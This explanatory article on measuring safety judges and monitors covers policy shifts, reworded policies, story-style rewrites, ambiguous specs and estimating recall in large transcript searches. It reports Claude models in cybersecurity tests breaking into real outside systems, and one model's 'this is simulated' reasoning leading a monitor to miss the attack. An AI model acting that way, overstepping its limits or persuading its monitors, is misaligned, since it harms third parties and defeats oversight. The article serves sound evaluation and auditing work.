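|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to double a dose | violation | compliant | violation |
| Insults the user | violation | violation | violation |
| Recommends a brand of painkiller | compliant | violation | compliant |
| Gives a delivery date | compliant | compliant | compliant |

Under the customer policy, the judge has an F1 of 100%. Under the hospital policy, it makes one correct flag, one wrong flag and one miss, for an F1 of 50%, which is lower than the 67% it would get by flagging all four replies. An auditor who tested only under the customer policy could not distinguish this judge from one that applies the policy it is given.

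Smaller changes are harder to notice. If a new policy changes the correct answer for 15% of outputs, a judge that was perfect under the old policy and keeps applying it is still right 85% of the time.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) compares image guards under five policies. Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy, 42 under another and 0 under the other three, while LlavaGuard-7B ranged from 17 to 66. Some of the spread comes from the policies themselves, since no model scored above 24 under one of the three policies where Llama Guard scored 0.

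### New information and new definitions

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they should. The judges were ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and three guard models: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. They mostly assessed users' requests. The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information on all of these topics except child sexual abuse.

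Each prompt gave the definition of "unsafe", then the request, then any extra information. In some experiments, demonstrations (sample cases) came before the definition.

To test how judges use new information, the researchers used 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the models' training data ended. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 6 points on average. Explanations from other requests made little difference, so the gain didn't come from longer prompts. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations didn't consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

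Changing the definition of safety changed the judges' verdicts much less than it should have. Variant A defined every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. Variant B defined any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct labels under each variant. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Leaving out the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two points.

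The researchers conclude that the judges mostly relied on their prior, the idea of safety they had acquired in training. New information about an unfamiliar word doesn't conflict with that prior, but a rule that defines self-harm content as safe does.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the definition counted a text as unsafe only if it mentioned ball sports. Most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sport and other harmless subjects, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. In the second, the judges applied the same definition to the multilingual requests, none of which mention sport. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, still got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

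The second test removed the word "safety" and asked judges to sort items into categories 1 and 2 by the same criteria. Without the word, judges changed their verdicts in response to a new definition more than twice as often. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe items flagged and the share of safe items passed. Guessing scores 50%.

| Definition | Requests, safe or unsafe | Requests, 1 or 2 | Answers, safe or unsafe | Answers, 1 or 2 |
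|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels fully reversed the drop on requests under variant A. Under variant B they hardly helped on requests, and they reduced accuracy on chatbot answers to the level of guessing. Changing more verdicts therefore doesn't always make more of them correct. Across all datasets, neutral labels improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under the two variants. The method is therefore worth trying, but only with labelled cases to check the result.

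Judges that adapted to one variant tended to adapt to the other, but how well they adapted was not significantly related to their accuracy under the basic policy, so a team with an unusual policy can't pick a suitable judge from an F1 ranking.

The study may understate what judges can do, because its prompts told them to answer without explaining.

A rigid judge also has some advantages. Alloula and colleagues warn that an adaptable judge is more vulnerable to wrong information in its prompt. Rigidity does little harm if a company's policy closely matches what the judge learned in training, but it becomes a problem when an auditor wants to know whether a system follows the company's own rules.

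### Tests with edited policies

Judges respond more strongly to some changes in policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents' actions and replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. For example, the strict policy might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Four small models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, changed 59%. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

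The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference from Alloula and colleagues' results. In the larger sample that Weng and colleagues drew on, people had labelled half of the records differently under strict and lenient standards. Many verdicts were therefore already borderline, whereas variant B asked judges to flag plainly harmless requests.

A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but still change too many or too few. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix as the larger sample, about half the verdicts should have changed. By that rough standard, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many (71%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32%).

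An evaluator also needs to check that verdicts stay the same when only the policy's wording changes. Weng and colleagues had three annotators confirm that each rewritten policy kept its meaning. They also reran identical prompts, because some verdicts change from one run to the next. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond this normal variation.

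GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often when the policy was reworded than between identical runs. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under reworded policies. Many of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since rewording didn't increase changes overall.

They propose publishing such results on a "Judge Card", along with the model version and settings. The card also has to name the policy, because GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording of the four small models under one policy and the most affected under another.

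Deleting a rule is a more direct test. If an output breaks only one rule, removing that rule makes the output compliant. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found in *LPG* that Qwen3-4B correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of such cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed for custom policies, switched in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules, which should have made no difference.

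The scoring should reward a judge only for following the change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with pairs in which the image stays the same but the policy reverses the correct answer. In the pharmacy example, the correct answer changes for the dose reply and the brand reply. The judge is right about each reply under one policy and wrong under the other, so it gets neither pair right and scores 0% on pairs, although its accuracy averages 75% across the two policies.

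Developers can also train judges to handle a changed definition of safety. *CoPE* (2025) describes a judge trained on contradictory policies for similar content, so that it could not get the right answers by applying a single idea of harm.

### The same answer written as a story

A judge's score may not carry over to a different style of writing, even under the same policy. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the labels in each style matched the originals.

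The bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. The stories had larger effects:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, story | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

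Three of the judges flagged fewer answers, both harmful and harmless, much as they would with a higher threshold. Llama Guard flagged slightly more. With only 50 harmful answers, WildGuard's five additional misses could partly be chance, but the HarmBench judge had 12.

The HarmBench judge flagged 55 of the original answers and 39 of the stories, although both sets contained the same number of harmful answers. A chatbot that tended to answer in stories would therefore look safer than one that gave the same harmful help in plain prose. An auditor can check for this by restyling a labelled sample to match the style of the system under test. Eiras and colleagues also found that text added to mislead a judge could distort its judgments far more than an innocent change of style.

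### When the rule is unclear

If two judges disagree about an output, one may have misread it, or the policy may allow both verdicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied such cases using the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict, collected responses from OpenAI models, and gave three judges the full specification.

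Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

These figures imply that each judge would get an F1 of only 61% to 68% if either of the others were the reference. Someone who took Claude's verdicts as correct would find that o3 missed almost half the violations and might conclude that o3 was a poor judge.

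The judges' explanations often suggest that their disagreements come from the specification instead. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. Both had understood the response, but the specification was unclear about whether an omission counts as inaccuracy.

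In another case, Claude was the more lenient judge. It accepted a chatbot's educational example of how a bank assesses loans, while o3 objected that the example lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights.

An evaluator can test this explanation by clarifying the clause and running the judges again. If the specification said that omitting an established theory counts as inaccuracy, both judges should reject the curriculum. If o3 still accepted it, the error would be o3's. Rerunning the original prompt first would show whether either verdict changes between runs.

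A better definition alone can't resolve some conflicts between principles. Under the specification, models should assume good intentions, but they also face restrictions on sharing dangerous information. For some research requests, refusing seems to violate the first principle and answering seems to violate the second. The policy's owner has to decide which takes priority, since a judge can't infer that from either clause alone.

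*CoPE* treats wording as clear if independent readers reach the same conclusions without conferring. Reference cases of both compliance and violation for each clause can help show raters and judges where the line is. For its rule against insults, the pharmacy could include "As I have explained twice, your neighbour has the parcel" as a compliant case and a similar reply that calls the customer stupid as a violation. The pharmacy should test the judge on cases that are not in the prompt, because a judge might copy the verdicts it has seen instead of applying the clause.

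Clarifying a rule can change which labels are correct, so evaluators need to relabel the affected cases before comparing new F1 scores with old ones.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Clear rules and a careful judge are not enough if the text lacks the fact that decides the case. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a file called "Team Reference Sheet" that only HR staff and managers may see, but nothing the agent can read mentions the restriction.

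The researchers ran five models on 120 office tasks of this kind, half of them designed to lead to a violation. Human reviewers found violations in 304 of the 600 resulting records. The filter with 96.06% precision but only 40.13% recall looked for cues such as sums of money and words like "salary". It flagged 127 records, of which 122 contained violations, and missed the other 182 records with violations.

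The filter was a simple pattern matcher, so a judge that understood text better would probably catch more violations. For example, it might guess from a file's contents that only managers should see it. But no judge, however capable, can always tell from the text alone whether a file is restricted. Suppose two companies have identical folders and their employees make identical requests, but only one company restricts the file. A judge that sees only the text must give both cases the same verdict, so it will either wrongly flag one case or miss a violation in the other.

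More generally, a judge cannot use the text to tell violations from non-violations when both have the same visible text. If a share q of the cases in such a group are violations, then within that group, flagging every case gives a precision of q and passing every case gives a recall of zero.

Giving the agents the company's general rules reduced violations from 286 to 122 out of 300 on the tasks designed to lead to a violation. The agents still didn't know which files and people the rules applied to. Results ranged from 15 violations in 60 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 for GPT-5.4 nano. The study doesn't count how many legitimate requests the agents refused, so some of the improvement could come from general caution.

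The researchers then built Sentinel, a checker with access to the missing facts, such as who may see each document and whether a contact still works with the company. Before an agent acts, Sentinel works out what the action would change and checks the result against seven rules. It caught 267 of the 304 violations and wrongly flagged five compliant records, for a precision of 98.2%, a recall of 87.8% and an F1 of 92.7%. The researchers counted 37 misses, including ten cases in which Sentinel would have asked the user for confirmation.

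These were favourable conditions, because the same team wrote the tasks, the facts and the rules, and Sentinel's records were complete. In a separate simulation, the researchers deleted records at random. Recall averaged 87% with 90% of the records and 52% with half of them. Some records mattered much more than others, and deleting just the most connected outside contact lowered recall by 23 points. A company that can't complete all its records could start with the people and files that appear most often in its agents' work.

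## Anthropic's 2026 searches of past transcripts

Sentinel's recall could be calculated because human reviewers had read all 600 records and found violations in 304. An auditor who searches a company's past transcripts can calculate precision by reading the flagged ones, but can't calculate recall without knowing how many violations are in the transcripts that nobody read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran several searches like this in 2026, and the first missed an incident that staff came across a few weeks later.

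### Three incidents, then a fourth

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, staff found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations.

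The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

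The violation rate was at least six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The victims couldn't help check this rate, because the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

According to Anthropic's September assessment, staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that was going to investigate the incidents. The July search had missed the set of transcripts containing it, which came from runs with internet access. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise unsolvable, repeatedly tried to abort it, and then broken into an outside party's machine. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

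The July search therefore found three of the four known incidents, a recall of at most 75%. Counted by run, it found six of seven, or at most 86%. Both figures are upper limits because any undiscovered incident would increase the total but not the number found.

The search seems to have lost the fourth incident by leaving out its transcript, not by misjudging it. The two kinds of failure multiply:

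Overall recall = share of violations in the searched transcripts × recall within those transcripts

If the July search caught everything in the transcripts it covered, its recall was 75%, and everything it missed was in transcripts it did not cover. A better judge would not have helped, and testing the judge on labelled transcripts would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's routine checks before July were likely to miss the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six violating runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

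### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cybersecurity tests, training tasks and logs from subordinate agents. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

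Finding all four known incidents is a very small test of recall. A search with a recall of 47% would still catch all four 5% of the time, so the result rules out only a recall below about 47%. Even that bound is generous, because the people who designed the scan already knew about the four incidents, and incidents that someone has already found may be easier to find than the rest.

Overall recall is also the product of the two stages' recall. If the first stage passed on 95% of violations and Claude caught 80% of those, overall recall would be 76% (these figures are invented). Claude could not catch any violations in the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside.

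The first stage was probably more reliable for this kind of violation, because a model that breaks into an outside system will usually leave an address in the transcript. There could be exceptions, such as a run that reached the internet through an internal relay and recorded only the relay's private address.

The second stage gives more reason to worry. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere to see which ones would have caught them.

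| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers for released models | caught | caught | caught |
| Claude Code's auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor for sabotage and recklessness | probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | caught | caught, about 50% of actions flagged |

The cybersecurity classifiers' perfect result doesn't mean much. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would likely have flagged a harmless run of the same exercise too. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

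The offline monitor's miss is more worrying. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The Claude reviewer in the wide scan did find the Mythos 5 incident, but it might have missed a similar run with more persuasive reasoning.

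The wide scan's clean result is also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it covers serious break-ins but not every case in which a model crossed a boundary. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used several misconfigurations in their test environments without compromising any outside system.

### Contractor chats with the biology filters off

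Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes another large search, which found no clear violation. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting kept the classifiers that block help with biological weapons from running on these conversations. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could review old flags.

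The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. For the review, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period and told it to flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
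| From deliberate red-teaming, in which people test the safeguards by attacking them | 378 |
| Left for staff to read | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone reading a sample of the unflagged exchanges. Without one, the review of the flags gives little evidence about what Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Precision and recall don't help either. With no true positives, recall is 0% if the search missed any violations and undefined if there were none. F1 is zero in both cases because the 62 flags count as false positives.

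Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts was also risky. The risk report acknowledges that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Nothing bad was found in the 30 transcripts that were read, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to 34 bad ones among the 378. The contractors' conversations were mostly short, so reading all 378 should have been manageable.

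### Self-assessment and relative recall

In October, Anthropic described a way to check current traffic that uses less computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction that has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the addition at under 2%.

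On Claude Fable 5, with a 1% limit on false positives like the ones in the Iris tests, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged. This is relative recall:

Relative recall = conversations flagged by both judges / conversations flagged by the reference judge

The denominator is known because the stronger classifier supplies it. But it leaves out every violation that classifier missed and includes every harmless conversation that classifier flagged.

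Suppose there are 1,000 real violations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 conversations, of which 600 are real violations and 200 are harmless. Self-assessment flags 624 of those 800, for a relative recall of 78%. Of the 624, 540 are real violations and 84 are harmless. At that same relative recall, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 54%, if it misses all 400 violations that the stronger classifier missed, to 94%, if it catches them all.

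The true figure would be towards the lower end if the two judges make the same mistakes, which there is some reason to expect. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to assess conversations from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and part of its training reward depended on how closely its priority scores matched that model's. If the reference classifier runs on a similar model, the 78% partly measures how well Claude copies the model it learned from.

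However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. 凤凰网 describes one case in which self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. If the stronger classifier missed violations like these, the published comparison would count them as false positives.

Recall per conversation may also understate how many offenders the method finds, because Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night. If someone has three violating conversations and self-assessment has a 22% chance of missing each one, it has only about a 1% chance of missing all three, assuming the misses are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the same disguise worked every time.

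### Recall by severity

Self-assessment flagged 78% of all the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier marked as high priority. The 94% figure is more useful to an auditor because recall pooled across all flagged conversations mostly reflects the most common kind of violation.

Here is an invented comparison of two judges on 1,000 violations, 100 of them severe:

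| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violations caught | 94 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Other violations caught | 686 of 900 | 740 of 900 |
| Pooled recall | 78% | 78% |
| Severe violations missed | 6 | 60 |

Judge B misses ten times as many severe violations as Judge A, but their pooled recall is the same. If they also raise the same number of false alarms, their F1 is the same. A pooled figure can also change with the mix of violations, even if the judge stays the same. If severe violations became half of the total, Judge A's recall would rise to 85% and Judge B's would fall to 61%.

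Measuring recall by severity requires severity labels, which the stronger classifier also supplied. A dangerous conversation is therefore left out of the high-priority cases if the classifier rated it as minor, and isn't counted at all if the classifier missed it. A skilled attacker is likely to produce conversations of both kinds. Having people check the priority ratings of a sample would help, especially where the two judges disagree.

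### Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts

The most direct way to look for missed violations is to read a random sample of what the search set aside. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contain violations, the chance of finding none in n random transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the same 95% upper limit that applied to GPT-5.4's false-positive rate:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up.

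Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random transcripts from the 472 million that never reached Claude in the wide scan, and find no violations. The limit on p is then 0.03%, so about 140,000 of the 472 million could still contain violations. The table shows how slowly the limit falls with larger samples. Anthropic's account of the scan doesn't describe a sample like this, so these figures are illustrative.

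| Transcripts read, no violations found | Violations that could remain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 140,000 |
| 100,000 | about 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 |

Finding no violations in a sample of 10,000 transcripts would therefore leave recall almost entirely uncertain. The scan found seven violating runs, and if it missed 140,000 more, its recall would be 0.005%. Nobody has reason to think recall was that low, but the sample couldn't rule it out. To rule out just four missed violations, reviewers would have to read about 250 million transcripts, more than half the total.

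Finding one violation in a sample of 10,000 transcripts would raise the estimate to about 47,000 violations across all the transcripts, with an upper limit of about 224,000. Sampling is much better for detecting that a search failed badly than for confirming that it missed only a few cases.

These limits also assume that reviewers notice every violation they read, which is a strong assumption, especially for long transcripts. If they notice only 70%, the limit after 10,000 clean transcripts rises from 140,000 to about 200,000. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and in one run, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it attacked the real company. Even at ten minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take one person about 1,670 hours to review. Anthropic has also found that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags on flawed training environments, so reviewers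 can miss problems even after a monitor flags them.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on the transcripts where a violation is most plausible, much as Pinterest does with its risk scores. Suppose 2 million of the unflagged transcripts came from cybersecurity exercises. Reading 10,000 of those and finding no violations would put an upper limit of about 600 on the misses in that group. The other 470 million would need different evidence, such as network records showing that the models had no route to the internet. Those records would be stronger evidence than any sample if they were accurate, but Anthropic had believed that the four exercises were offline too.

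### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share already has marks. An auditor can do the same with two independent searches of the same transcripts:

Estimated total = finds in search A × finds in search B / finds in both

Suppose search A finds 40 violations, search B finds 30, and 20 are in both. B caught 20 of A's 40, so its recall is about 50%. By the same reasoning, A's recall is 20/30, or about 67%. If B's 30 finds are half of all violations, the total is about 60. The two searches together found 50 different violations, so about 10 remain.

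The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same cases. Suppose there are 120 break-ins, and in half of them the model writes convincingly that everything is simulated. Two Claude-based searches each catch 10% of those 60 and 80% of the rest.

| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Found by search A | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Found by search B | 48 | 6 | 54 |
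| Found by both, on average | 38.4 | 0.6 | 39 |

The formula gives 54 × 54 / 39, or about 75. The searches found 69 different violations between them, so an auditor would conclude that about six remain, when the real number is 51. The large overlap shows only that both searches are good at finding the same cases, not that they are thorough. If each search instead tends to find what the other misses, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

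Anthropic's July search found three incidents and the wide scan found four, including the same three, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. That would mean the two searches together found every incident. The estimate isn't reliable, though, because the numbers are very small and the searches weren't independent, since the people who designed the wide scan knew what the July search had found.

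A second search would be more useful if it relied on different evidence. It could rerun the review without the models' written reasoning, since removing that reasoning made such a difference in the Mythos 5 case. It could also check network logs for connections to outside machines, without reading the transcripts. Reports from victims are a third source, and probably the most independent, but they would have added nothing in July.

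### Planting known violations

An auditor can also add transcripts with known violations to the set, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many of them the search flags. If the search flags 90 of 100 planted violations and finds 18 real ones, its recall is about 90% and the set contains about 20 real violations.

Planting works however rare the real violations are, because every added transcript tests recall, whereas almost every transcript that people read in a random sample is harmless. By the rule of three, if a search flags all 300 planted violations, we can say with 95% confidence that its recall on violations like those is at least 99%.

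It also makes an empty result informative. Suppose the contractor review had a proven recall of 90%. Its chance of missing two unrelated cases of misuse would be 1%, so finding none would be good evidence that there was at most one. Anthropic may already have the material for this test. The contractors' red-teaming sessions included deliberate attempts to get harmful biological content, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of their transcripts. Dividing the flagged attempts by all the attempts that contained such content would give an estimate of recall, but The Next Web's account doesn't include the total number of attempts that contained it.

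Similarly, the searches for break-ins could use runs from Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents. In one set of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, which would provide about 120 violations to plant. The transcripts would need some editing, because any signs that they were simulated could make them easier or harder to flag than real violations.

Some companies use entirely artificial cases. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries on synthetic conversations and reported that it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, far more than in real traffic. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but it could be lower in real traffic if users phrase their questions differently from the synthetic ones, as someone who wants to avoid detection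 probably would.

It also matters where the auditor plants the violations. If Anthropic had added 100 planted violations to the 141,006 runs in July, the search might have flagged all of them and still missed the January incident, which seems to have been in a set of transcripts the search never covered. To test the whole process, the auditor would have to run the planted cases in the evaluation environments and let the usual systems store the transcripts.

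A judge may do well on planted violations because it trained on similar ones. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tested for this by removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which categories to leave out, and an auditor can plant only the kinds of violation somebody has thought of. For example, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.
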